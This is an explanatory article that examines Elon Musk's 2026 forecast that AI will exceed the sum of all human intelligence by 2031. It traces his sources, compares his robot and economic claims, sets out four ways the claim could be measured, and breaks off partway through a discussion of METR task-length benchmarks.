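# Musk's forecast that AI will surpass all human intelligence by 2031

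## What Musk predicted in May 2026 and in later remarks

Elon Musk, chief executive of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, forecast in May 2026 that artificial intelligence (AI) would exceed the sum of all human intelligence within five years. He also forecast at least 100 million humanoid robots over the same period, and a doubling of the world economy. Musk has a business interest in the outcome, since Tesla is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus and SpaceX owns the AI company xAI. He made similar forecasts throughout 2026, but their dates and amounts do not always match.

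Debates about the future of AI usually focus on two other milestones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any mental task a person can do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every mental task. Musk's measure, the sum of all human intelligence, is the mental capacity of all living people taken together, and he has not defined it further. A very large number of AGI systems might reach that sum even if none of them outdid a gifted person. One superintelligent system might outclass every living scientist and still do less mental work than humanity as a whole.

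### The Forbes interview

Musk gave the interview to Randall Lane, chief content officer of the business magazine Forbes, at a dinner in Palo Alto on Monday 18 May 2026. Earlier that day he had lost a lawsuit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Musk had accused OpenAI of breaking a promise to operate as a nonprofit, but the jury found that he had sued too late. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported that the jurors in Oakland, California, heard three weeks of testimony and took two hours to reject his claims. According to Forbes' *Musk Vows Appeal After Losing $150 Billion OpenAI Lawsuit* (2026), he dismissed the decision as a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal. Forbes covered the interview in *Elon Musk Interview*, and other outlets paraphrased his forecasts.

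The robot forecast has the clearest link to the interview. EconoTimes' *Musk Sees 100 Million Humanoid Robots by 2031* (2026) reports that Musk predicted at least 100 million humanoid robots worldwide in five years, and perhaps as many as 1 billion. Both figures are for all the robots in existence at one time, not annual sales, which are much smaller while the total is still building up.

The sourcing for the other two predictions is less direct. Dengi.ua's *1 Billion AI-Powered Robots and a Doubling of the Global Economy* attributes to Musk the view that AI will surpass the combined total of human intelligence in five years, and that the world will by then have 100 million to 1 billion humanoid robots, doubling the world economy. The site took this from a blog post by Roman Komyza, an economist, and did not mention Forbes. The Forbes interview is probably the origin, because it gives the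 same range for the number of robots. Still, the statement passed through a blogger and a news site, so its exact wording deserves little trust.

The time horizon of the economic forecast depends on Musk's exact words, which are not established. In Dengi.ua's headline, the five years cover both the doubling of the economy and the arrival of the robots. In the text below it, they cover only the arrival of the robots, and the doubling follows from the robots at no stated date. Musk may have meant that the economy will be twice as large by 2031, or that a robot workforce of that size would double the economy once it was in operation, which could take much longer. The five-year horizon for the economy is therefore an interpretation that rests largely on one headline.

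International Business Times' *Elon Musk Warns AI Advancing Far Faster Than Most Realize* (2026) reported on 30 May that Musk had written on X, "I don't think most people understand just how quickly machine intelligence is advancing." But the post came from @ElonomyX, which is not Musk's account, and the report does not connect it with Forbes.

The words also appear to be old. Shortlist's *Real life Tony Stark fears AI could 'delete' humans* quoted Musk as saying, at a Vanity Fair conference in San Francisco, "I don't think most people understand how quickly artificial intelligence is advancing." In both versions he added that progress was much faster than almost anyone realized, even within Silicon Valley. Fortune (2014) covered the same conference in October 2014. The account most likely recirculated a remark more than eleven years old, in which case the quotation is not evidence about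 the pace of AI in 2026.

Musk still holds this opinion. In an interview on the Moonshots podcast, which Fortune (2026) covered in January, he said that most people underestimate AI. In July he complained in The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* that people "don't realise that what I'm saying will come to pass".

### The dates for AI

The uncertainty about Musk's exact wording in May matters less for the AI forecast, because he made nearly the same forecast in his own words on other occasions. In the Moonshots interview, he was "confident" that AI would exceed all humans combined by 2030, and he expected AGI in 2026. Later in January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said AI would be "smarter than all of humanity collectively", "probably by 2030 or 2031". The Sociable and PPC Land both carry this wording. Musk also said at Davos that AI might be smarter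 than any one human by the end of 2026, and would be by 2027 at the latest.

The best substitute for the missing Forbes sentence comes from July. *Elon Musk on AI* (2026) is a partial transcript of a clip that The Economist released on 23 July, from an interview with its editor-in-chief, Zanny Minton Beddoes. Musk told her that AI "may exceed the sum of human intelligence" in around five years. When she repeated the number, he answered, "Roughly five years is my guess." The timeframe and the comparison with total human intelligence match those of May, but Musk was less confident than in January. He called the forecast a guess in this, its clearest surviving version, which matters for scoring it in 2031.

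Musk then added that "there really won't be anything that AI can't do better than humans", except perhaps being human. This describes superintelligence, or something close to it. Within a few sentences, Musk had moved from a claim about total mental capacity to one about how well AI does each task. He treated the two milestones as the same event, but they could happen years apart.

Musk's five-year deadline has also moved later as he has repeated it. It falls in January 2031 if counted from his Davos remarks, May 2031 from the Forbes interview, and July 2031 from the Economist interview. The shift is small, and he was plainly speaking in round numbers. But a forecast that always stays five years away can never be proved wrong, so it makes sense to judge the May version by its own deadline of May 2031.

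The nearer milestone has changed more. On 1 September, Musk addressed a meeting on innovation of the G20, the group of major economies, in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. According to *Elon Musk Warns Against AI Regulation, Predicts 1 Billion Humanoid Robots* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a summary of the video posted on the forum Free Republic, he expected AI to master digital and software tasks at a "Stockfish level" within 12 to 18 months, or between September 2027 and March 2028. At Davos in January, he had predicted an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2027 at the latest, without limiting the forecast to digital work. The newer forecast covers only work done on a computer, but its standard is arguably higher, since Stockfish is a chess program that easily beats the best human players. A forum user's summary is thin evidence that Musk changed his mind, but it suggests that the steps towards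 2031 are less settled than the date.

Two other statements help to explain why Musk expects such speed. On 11 March, at the Abundance Summit, a technology conference, he said that AI had entered a stage of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. According to Longport, he thought this process could be fully automated as early as 2027. The other statement concerns compute, the computing capacity that AI needs for training and use. Musk told an interviewer in February that within five years his companies and others would every year put "more AI in space than the cumulative total on earth", as Fortune (2026) reported. He argued that utilities cannot build power plants, and manufacturers cannot supply gas and wind turbines, as fast as AI needs them.

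According to the summary of his remarks at the G20 meeting, Musk put the power shortfall for AI data centers at 15 gigawatts by 2027, while production of AI chips grows by 40 to 50 percent a year. By his account, electricity is a bottleneck on Earth, and his solution is a space industry that would also have to grow enormously within the same five years.

### Robots and the economy

In May Musk thought a billion humanoid robots were possible within five years, but in September he changed the timeframe to ten. EconoTimes pointed out the difference. *Elon Musk says robots could outnumber humans* (Gomez, 2026) also reported the ten-year forecast, along with Musk's expectation that robots will eventually outnumber people.

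The later statement fits the lower end of the May range quite well but the upper end badly. If there were 100 million robots in 2031, the number would need to grow by about 58 percent a year to reach a billion in 2036, which is fast but coherent as a forecast. If there were already a billion in 2031, a forecast of just over a billion for 2036 would mean that growth had nearly stopped. The September remark therefore suggests that Musk expects 100 million robots in 2031, not a billion.

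Musk had sounded even more cautious in January, when *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that he expected a slow start for Tesla's robot and self-driving taxi. A slow start does not rule out 100 million robots in 2031, particularly as the forecast covers all manufacturers, but it means most of them would have to be built in the last years before the deadline. At the G20 meeting, Musk also said that a robot's usefulness depends on its AI software, its onboard chips, and its dexterity, especially of the hands.

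Musk's statements on the economy disagree the most, and his May forecast implies the lowest growth. He predicted then that the economy would double in five years, which requires growth of about 15 percent a year. Benzinga's *Elon Musk Predicts A New Economy* (2025) reports that in December 2025 he suggested triple-digit growth was possible in about five years. Growth at that rate doubles an economy in a year or less. At the Abundance Summit in March, he said the world economy could grow tenfold in ten years. That requires about 26 percent a year, which at a steady pace would more than triple the economy in the first five years.

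By September the figure had dropped to 20 to 30 percent. SmokingJoe's summary of the G20 speech presents this as AI's effect on the global economy and gives no date. Musk probably meant the gain from language models, judging by his conversation with the biographer Walter Isaacson for the podcast The Builders. In 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a selection from the conversation in Chinese translation, he credits language models alone with raising world output by about 20 to 30 percent, or some $30 trillion. He argues that humanoid robots can change the physical world and would set off exponential growth. The site dates the broadcast to 20 October, but Stan's *Musk tells Isaacson only AI and robots can fix US debt* (2026) had already covered the conversation on 17 October.

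On these figures, AI software would supply at most about a third of the increase needed to double the economy, and robots and ordinary growth would have to supply the rest. This agrees with Dengi.ua's paraphrase, in which robots double the economy. If the robots come late, Musk's numbers no longer add up to a doubling by 2031.

According to the G20 summary, Musk believes that robots will eventually be five times as productive as humans. If that applies to each robot, 100 million robots would do the work of 500 million people, and a billion would do the work of 5 billion. Musk's range for 2031 therefore covers very different economies, but he has predicted the same doubling for both ends of it.

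Musk's forecast that world output will double is also in tension with his remarks about money. The Economist reported that he expects robots to bring such abundance within ten years that money becomes meaningless. Fore (2026), in *Elon Musk says money might ‘not even matter’ in the future*, reported similar remarks in September. In December Money.pl's *Elon Musk o "epickim dochodzie" i przyszłości AI. Co planuje?* (2026) added his prediction of a "universal epic income" within a decade. Statisticians measure world output, the value of all goods and services produced in a year, in money, so no statistic could show a doubling if prices had lost their meaning. Musk's dates mostly avoid this conflict, since he expects the abundance around 2036, five years after the doubling is due.

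The table below lists his 2026 statements in order. Where the date of a remark is uncertain, it gives the date of the report.

| Date in 2026 | Occasion | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 January (report) | Moonshots podcast | AGI in 2026; AI exceeds all humans combined by 2030 | Fortune |
| 22 January (report) | Remarks on Tesla's production | "Agonizingly slow" start for Optimus | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
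| January | World Economic Forum, Davos | AI smarter than any one human by the end of 2026 or in 2027, and than all of humanity by 2030 or 2031 | The Sociable, PPC Land |
| 6 February (report) | Interview on AI in space | In five years, yearly launches of AI into space exceed all AI on Earth | Fortune |
| 11 March | Abundance Summit | World economy could grow tenfold in ten years | Longport |
| 18 May | Forbes interview | At least 100 million humanoid robots in five years, perhaps 1 billion | EconoTimes |
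| May (probably the same interview) | Second-hand paraphrase | AI exceeds the sum of human intelligence in five years; robots double the world economy | Dengi.ua |
| 23 July | The Economist | AI "may exceed" the sum of human intelligence in roughly five years; abundance by 2036 | *Elon Musk on AI* |
| 1 September | G20 innovation meeting | More than 1 billion humanoid robots in ten years; AI adds 20 to 30 percent to the world economy | EconoTimes, SmokingJoe |
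| 28 September (report) | Remarks on work and education | An "age of abundance" in which money might not matter | Fore |
| October | The Builders podcast | Language models alone add 20 to 30 percent to world output, and robots far more | 虎嗅网 |
| 7 December (report) | Remarks on AI, space and politics | "Universal epic income" within a decade | Money.pl |

### Three claims for May 2031

The forecast bundles together predictions that could succeed or fail separately, and the evidence for what Musk said is better for some than for others. With the five years counted from the Forbes interview, it comes to this:

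1. By 18 May 2031, AI exceeds the sum of all human intelligence. Musk's statements at Davos and to The Economist support both the content and the date. He has not explained how anyone would measure the sum.
2. By the same date, at least 100 million humanoid robots exist worldwide. A billion would exceed the forecast, and a total below 100 million would refute it. The reported wording contains no rule for which machines count as humanoid.
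3. By the same date, the world economy is at least twice as large as in May 2026. This is the least secure of the three as a record of what Musk said, because the deadline comes from a second-hand account. That account also leaves open whether he meant real output, which excludes inflation, or output at current prices, which would be easier to double.

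## How to measure the sum of all human intelligence

Checking whether AI has exceeded the sum of all human intelligence requires deciding what to add up. Intelligence has no unit that can be summed across people, as weight does. An IQ score only shows where a person ranks among others of the same age. Test makers set the average at 100 and scale the results so that about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Two people who each score 100 therefore do not have a combined intelligence of 200, and a total for 8 billion people would be just as meaningless.

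Psychologists have an established concept of general intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor behind this pattern *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes it as surprising that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without drawing on this research. But *g* would not make Musk's phrase measurable, because it describes how individuals differ, not how much intelligence a population holds.

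Musk's remarks suggest several measures. Fortune reported that in the Moonshots interview he spoke of "intelligence density per gigabyte", meaning how capable an AI model is for its file size. He thought models were a factor of 100 below their potential, and he expected a tenfold improvement every year, counting better computers and larger budgets. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk Says AI Will Exceed Human Intelligence* (2026) reports that in April he tied machine intelligence to energy, with the output of a star as its ceiling. He added that such an intelligence would "solve everything you can possibly think of". AI could pass humanity on one of these measures many years before it did so on another.

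In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three forms that an intelligence greater than ours could take. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organization. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, much as humans are smarter than chimpanzees.

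The word "sum" suggests the collective form, which is largely a matter of quantity. But in *Elon Musk on AI*, Musk compared humans in a world of advanced AI to chimpanzees, which suggests a difference in quality. Four measures cover most of what he could have meant: total compute, performance against the best human, the amount of skilled work done, and success with problems humanity has not solved.

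### Comparing AI compute with human brains

The most literal way to form a sum is to estimate how many operations per second a human brain is worth, multiply by the number of people, and compare the result with all the AI chips in the world. AI passes the threshold when the chips can perform more operations than the brains. If the installed compute doubles at a steady pace, the waiting time is:

years = doubling time × log2(population × operations per brain ÷ installed AI compute)

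The fraction in brackets is the factor by which compute still has to grow. Its base-2 logarithm is the number of doublings needed.

The least certain input is the brain's computing power. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods of estimating it. The method he trusted most estimates the computation needed to reproduce the brain's mechanisms. Signals pass through the brain's synapses, the connections between nerve cells, about 10^13 to 10^15 times a second in total. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, matching the brain takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

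Carlsmith gave less weight to a method that starts with a part of the brain whose function computers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. He used a third method to set an upper bound, based on the brain's energy use and the minimum energy that computation physically requires. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required. He also warned that the science is far from settled.

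The figures for AI chips come mainly from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. It counts compute in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used for AI in 2023 and 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. One H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which is the conversion factor in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so the total was about 4×10^22 FLOP/s. On Carlsmith's central estimate, each H100 is equivalent to about two brains, and all the AI chips in the world were equivalent to about 40 million.

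The newest growth estimate comes from Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, which found that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, contrast this with growth of roughly sixfold in 2023. The formula requires the growth rate of the total stock of compute, not of new sales, but the difference is small here. When sales grow this fast, recent sales make up most of the stock, and the two soon grow at the same rate. Emberson's older *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gave a higher estimate for the stock itself, 3.3-fold per year since 2022, a period that includes the surge of 2023.

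With these inputs, 8 billion brains at 10^15 FLOP/s total 8×10^24 FLOP/s, or 200 times the AI compute of late 2025. AI compute would have to double 7.6 times to reach that total. If it doubles every nine months, it would get there in 5.7 years, in about September 2031, four months after Musk's deadline. If it doubles every seven months, it would get there in mid-2030. To meet the deadline exactly, AI compute would have to grow about 2.7-fold per year.

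The close match with Musk's date depends on choosing the middle of Carlsmith's range. A factor of ten in the brain estimate adds or removes 3.3 doublings, or about two and a half years at the current pace:

| Operations per brain (FLOP/s) | Total for 8 billion people (FLOP/s) | Doublings needed from the end of 2025 | Date if compute doubles every nine months | Date if it doubles every seven months |
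|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 8×10^22 | 1.0 | Late 2026 | Mid-2026 |
| 10^14 | 8×10^23 | 4.3 | Early 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| 10^15 | 8×10^24 | 7.6 | Late 2031 | Mid-2030 |
| 10^16 | 8×10^25 | 11.0 | Early 2034 | Mid-2032 |
| 10^17 | 8×10^26 | 14.3 | Late 2036 | Mid-2034 |

The date when AI compute would match that of all human brains varies by ten years across Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's compute. If the brain needed 10^21 FLOP/s, AI compute would not catch up until about 2046.

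The other inputs matter much less, because a factor of two in any of them moves the date by only nine months. World population growth by 2031 adds about a month. Using Epoch AI's estimate of chips in operation at the end of 2025 (12 to 16 million H100-equivalents) instead of chips sold moves the date to between the end of 2031 and the spring of 2032. The margins of error in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* are mostly about 1.5-fold in either direction, or five months. Counting operations on 16-bit numbers, which a chip can typically perform only half as fast, delays the date by another nine months.

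A more recent figure for the stock of AI compute would make the date slightly earlier. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that the large sites Epoch AI tracks held about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or 27 percent of deployed AI compute. This implies a world total of about 44 million, compared with about 35 million under the nine-month trend. But the 12 million include sites still under construction, so the comparison is rough.

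A greater doubt is whether compute can keep growing at this rate for five more years. Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. It also estimates that the computing power a dollar of chips buys has historically grown about 30 percent a year. If that continued, increasing compute sales 2.5-fold a year would require spending to almost double annually, to about $26 trillion in 2031, or roughly a quarter of today's world output. New compute grew considerably faster than spending in 2025, but even if that gap stayed as wide, spending would still need to reach about $10 trillion in 2031.

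Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates the economy. So on the compute measure, Musk's AI forecast depends partly on his forecast for world output. If spending stayed at its 2026 level and chips improved by 30 percent a year, AI compute would not reach 8×10^24 FLOP/s until around 2039, even if no chip wore out.

The strongest argument for the compute measure is that operations per second can be added together and researchers already publish the data. Because AI needs hardware to think, the calculation also shows whether the hardware Musk's forecast requires could exist by 2031. On the central estimate, all or nearly all of it could.

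The main flaw is that this method measures hardware rather than intelligence. Carlsmith's estimates are for a computer with the right software, "which may be very hard to create", and he did not try to say how hard. He also assumed enough memory and fast enough connections to keep the processors busy. Both matter for running agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Li explains in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* that running agents depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the capacity of the world's chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which their raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Raw compute therefore understated the progress of AI hardware in that year. But there is no comparable estimate of the brain in terms of agent capacity, so nobody can use the faster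 rate in the formula.

Much AI compute also does work that few people would call thinking. Epoch AI estimated that the five best-equipped developers of advanced AI used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Other uses include the recommendation systems that choose advertisements and posts for social media.

If a brain is worth 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, AI compute overtook humanity's in the second half of 2026. That doesn't show that AI had surpassed all human intelligence, because the chips were clearly not doing the mental work of 8 billion people.

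Musk probably didn't get 2031 from this calculation. At the tenfold yearly improvement he described in January, AI would close a 200-fold gap in 2.3 years, by the spring of 2028. He either had a much higher threshold in mind or never did the calculation.

### Outperforming the best human at every mental task

Musk explained to The Economist that AI would be able to do everything better than humans. This standard compares AI with humans task by task instead of adding up human intelligence. AI meets it when the best AI system does better than the best person at every mental task.

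This is far more demanding than most definitions of AGI. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, and colleagues defined it as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the breadth and level of its mental abilities. To make the definition testable, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into separate abilities and which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on mental tests. They tested AI on ten of these abilities, including reading and writing, memory, and speed, with tasks adapted from those psychologists give to people.

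The definition's great advantage is that it compares AI with a single well-educated adult, because psychologists know how such adults perform. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, rates the definition highly for stating its reference group precisely. Musk's phrase, which refers to everyone at once and names no tests, would do badly by that criterion.

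The psychological definition also shows why breadth matters. AI systems tested in 2024 and 2025 were very strong in areas that depend on knowledge but had serious deficits elsewhere, notably in storing long-term memories. Under a standard that covers every task, the weakest ability decides the result, so a high average cannot hide such deficits.

Getting from AGI to Musk's standard means replacing the well-educated adult with the best person in each field. *Levels of AGI* (2023), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, takes this step. It separates how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can handle, and ranks performance by the share of skilled adults the system outdoes. At the highest level, which the paper calls artificial superintelligence, AI outperforms all humans across a wide range of tasks. That is slightly easier to meet than Musk's standard, which allows almost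 no exceptions.

This measure is useful because it comes closest to Musk's own words and because one good counterexample would refute the claim. If human mathematicians, translators or trial lawyers still did some mental task better than any AI in May 2031, he would be wrong by his own account.

Confirming the claim is much harder, because no list of mental tasks is complete. Musk also made an exception for "being human perhaps", and a generous reader could stretch that exception to cover almost any failure. If audiences still preferred human comedians, for example, one could say that comedy is part of being human. A fair test would have to settle such cases in advance. One solution is to have people judge only the product, such as a written diagnosis or a joke on a page, without knowing whether a human or an AI made it.

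The standard also leaves out quantity, which the word "sum" implies. AI could meet it even if the best systems were so expensive to run that they did far less mental work than humanity.

### Counting skilled mental work

A third approach measures how much skilled mental work AI does rather than how clever it is. Each piece of work that AI completes to an acceptable standard counts as the estimated hours a skilled person would have needed. AI passes the threshold when its total for a year exceeds the hours that people spend on such work.

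*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) provides the best available figures for the supply side. AI chip production depends on a scarce type of memory, so the paper uses projected shipments of that memory from 2025 to 2027 to estimate how many chips manufacturers can make, then multiplies this by the number of agents one chip can run at once. With the most capable models of 2026, the agents could work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents at once. Working around the clock, they would match the hours of 8 billion full-time workers.

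These results roughly agree with the compute measure. If the nine-month trend holds, the chips sold from 2025 to 2027 will come to about 130 million H100-equivalents, or 260 million brains at Carlsmith's central estimate. Li and Bye's figures imply about 30 million to 170 million top-level agents running at once, or 1.9 billion cheaper ones. An agent is not a brain, so the agreement does not confirm Carlsmith's estimate, but it does suggest that 10^15 FLOP/s is a reasonable order of magnitude for a system that does office work.

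But hours alone are a poor measure of intelligence. The world's workforce is smaller than 4 billion people, so AI running on cheap models could supply more than twice its working hours by the end of 2027, long before Musk's date. Li and Bye stress that they compared only hours and that the quality of the agents' work varies. An hour an agent spends repeating a failed attempt would count as much as an hour of good engineering.

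Intelligence can also be measured in money, which gives a very different answer. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the compute served paying customers at October 2026 prices, it would earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Workers around the world earn roughly half of world output, or more than $50 trillion a year. By revenue, AI would supply at most about a tenth of the value of human labor. Revenue is also a flawed measure, because the same work counts for less whenever AI companies cut their prices.

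Measuring AI output in hours of acceptable work, with each task counted as the time a skilled person would need to do it, would avoid both problems. This measure has a strong claim to be the right reading of "sum", because amounts of work can be added without a theory of intelligence. It would also count only the work AI does in practice, so a powerful system that nobody used would add nothing to the total.

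The main flaw is that nobody collects the data. Statistical offices would have to sample the work that AI does across the economy and have experts judge its quality. They would also need a rule for work that no one would have paid a person to do. If an agent writes a thousand versions of a report and its user reads one, counting all thousand would greatly inflate the total. The total could also be low because companies were slow to adopt AI, however intelligent it is.

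### Solving problems that humanity has not solved

The last measure compares the problems AI can solve with those humanity as a whole has solved. If a problem has stayed open despite decades of effort, people have been unable to solve it even with all their universities, libraries and laboratories. An AI that solves it without substantial human help has surpassed humanity on that problem. Musk's remark about an intelligence that would solve everything fits this measure well.

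A list of important open problems from many fields, fixed in advance, is a better standard than a single success. AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, and few people concluded that AI had surpassed all human intelligence. AI would pass if it solved most of the listed problems by the deadline, or if it solved them several times faster than researchers had solved comparable problems before AI could help. The comparison has to be with past research because hardly any researchers will be working without AI by 2031.

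Unlike the others, this measure compares AI with humanity's collective effort without requiring an estimate of how large that effort is. The results can also be very clear, because a computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, and engineers can test whether a new material has the properties its designer promised.

A list of unsolved problems is a weak test because the problems that are easiest to check are not a fair sample of mental work. A list drawn mostly from mathematics would reveal little about AI's ability in diplomacy or teaching. In other fields, the evidence may take too long to gather. Musk mentioned longevity as something AI would solve, but doctors would need decades to confirm that a treatment lets people live much longer, however quickly an AI discovered it. Some problems also remain unsolved because few people have tried them, not because they are hard, and a list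 that included many of those would overstate AI's ability.

### Whether intelligence adds up

A common objection to Musk's forecast is that intelligence cannot be summed. On this view, a million average people do not equal one Einstein, and adding more of them would not produce the theory of relativity. Bostrom similarly doubts that an office building full of hack writers could have produced anything as good as *In Search of Lost Time*, which Marcel Proust wrote alone.

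Organizations, by contrast, can do more than the sum of what their members could do separately. Thousands of people working together routinely design and build airliners. No individual knows how to design and build every part, and none could do it alone, however long they lived.

Whether people's intelligence can be added together therefore depends on the task. In the 1970s, the psychologist Ivan Steiner classified group tasks by how members' contributions combine. In additive tasks, such as sorting a large archive, the group's output is the sum of its members' output. In disjunctive tasks, such as finding a proof, one success is enough, so the best member matters most. In conjunctive tasks, such as running a nuclear power plant without an accident, the weakest member limits the group's performance.

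If each person has an independent chance *p* of solving a disjunctive task, the chance that at least one of *N* people solves it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With a million people and a one-in-a-million chance each, this is 63 percent. If *p* is zero, the group's chance is zero no matter how many people it has. The Einstein objection is correct about problems that no amount of ordinary ability can solve, but it does not apply to every hard problem.

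Defenders of the forecast can answer that AI systems work together far better than people do. Every person spends years learning what others already know, and a large team loses much of its time to meetings and misunderstandings. A developer can copy a trained AI model as often as the hardware allows, and every copy starts with the same knowledge. If one copy discovers a better method, the developer can pass it to all the others. The copies might divide up a project as large as an airliner without most of the training, meetings and misunderstandings that slow a company.

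This reply is convincing for work that can be divided, and it implies that AI could match humanity's output with much less than the summed capacity of 8 billion brains. Most of what a brain does in a day goes to seeing, moving and ordinary life. People do not pool their minds either, and millions of them solve the same problems separately.

The reply is weaker for breakthroughs, because the formula above assumes independent attempts and identical copies share the same blind spots. If a million copies of one model all make the same mistake on a problem, they may be worth only a handful of separate attempts. Developers can add some variety with random choices, different instructions or a mix of models, but they cannot assume that this will produce a million independent ideas. For the copies to share what one of them has learned, someone also has to store it where the others can use it, or train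 the model again.

The objection therefore applies most strongly to the compute measure, which gives a million modest minds and one brilliant mind the same score if they use the same number of operations. It applies less to the count of skilled work, which includes only finished work of acceptable quality. It does not apply to the best-human and open-problem measures, because neither is a sum.

### Which measures could resolve the claim in 2031

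The compute measure cannot settle the claim, even though it will probably have the best data. Carlsmith's range of brain estimates puts the threshold anywhere between 8×10^22 FLOP/s, which AI chips have probably passed already, and 8×10^26 FLOP/s, which they would reach around 2036 at the current pace. The verdict in May 2031 would therefore depend on which estimate the judge preferred. Compute is still worth tracking because a sharp slowdown in its growth before 2030 would remove one of the main reasons to expect the forecast to come true.

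The count of skilled work could in principle resolve the forecast, but only if statistical offices or research groups began regular surveys well before the deadline. Without them, the judges would have to use hours or revenue, which lead to opposite conclusions.

The best-human measure could disprove Musk's claim quickly and cheaply. An organizer could invite anyone to propose a mental task at which people are still better, have leading experts and AI systems attempt it under the same conditions, and have judges compare the results without knowing which came from people. One clear and repeatable human victory would show that his July statement was false. If a well-funded search over several months found none, that would be strong evidence in his favor, though it would show that AI surpasses each person, not necessarily all people together.

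A fixed list of open problems could provide that missing comparison with humanity as a whole. Someone would have to draw it up soon, because a later list could not include problems that AI had solved in the meantime. They would also have to include problems from well beyond mathematics and favor those whose solutions experts can check within months.

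## How to tell whether AI is advancing fast enough

Judging Musk's forecast before 2031 means asking how fast AI is improving and whether it can keep up that pace. The second half of 2026 produced a good deal of evidence on both. AI is improving very quickly on tasks whose results a computer can check, but the results on work that depends on judgment are weaker and harder to interpret.

### Why Musk expects such speed

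Musk has given four main reasons for his forecast in interviews: more compute, more capable models of the same size, data centers in orbit, and AI that improves itself. They are most persuasive together because their effects multiply. In the Moonshots interview, he described a tenfold yearly improvement. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, better software has to supply only the remaining factor of four. Five years at this rate would make AI 100,000 times better, though it is unclear what unit he had in mind.

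With more compute, developers can train larger models on more data, run more copies of a model, or give each copy longer to work on a problem. Each further step in a model's performance tends to take several times as much compute as the one before, so steady progress requires exponential growth in hardware.

Musk thinks a model's intelligence per gigabyte could rise a hundredfold. A model is a file of numbers that training adjusts, and developers already get more out of each gigabyte by storing each number less precisely, choosing better training data, or training a small model to imitate a large one. Memory is scarce on AI chips, so if a model took up a hundredth of the space, the same hardware could run many more copies of it. The human brain needs only about 20 watts, which suggests there is plenty of room for improvement. But if the hundredfold gain supplied the whole tenfold gain each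 year, it would be used up in two years, and the gains in the other three years would have to come from another source.

Musk proposes the orbital data centers as a way around the shortage of electricity. In February he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within 36 months. A solar panel in a suitable orbit gets constant sunlight, with no clouds or atmosphere in the way, and collects roughly five times as much energy in a year as one in a sunny place on the ground. It needs no batteries, land or grid connection. Satellites would carry both the chips and the panels, send results down by radio or laser, and shed heat through large radiators, because space has no air or water to cool them.

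Musk's strongest reason is recursive self-improvement, which he said in March had already begun. It could speed up progress without limit or hardly at all, depending on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability takes 1.5 times as much research as the last. If each doubling also doubles the speed of research, the next one takes only three quarters as long. If the first doubling took four months, the second would take three, and any number of doublings would fit within 16 months unless something else slowed progress. If each doubling makes research only 1.3 times as fast, every doubling takes about 15 percent longer than the last, and progress slows down even though AI is doing the research.

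### The length of tasks AI can complete

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks, six times each. METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives it a 50 percent chance of success.

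The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long the AI works. The 50 percent success rate is an average, and the AI's chance of success varies even among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

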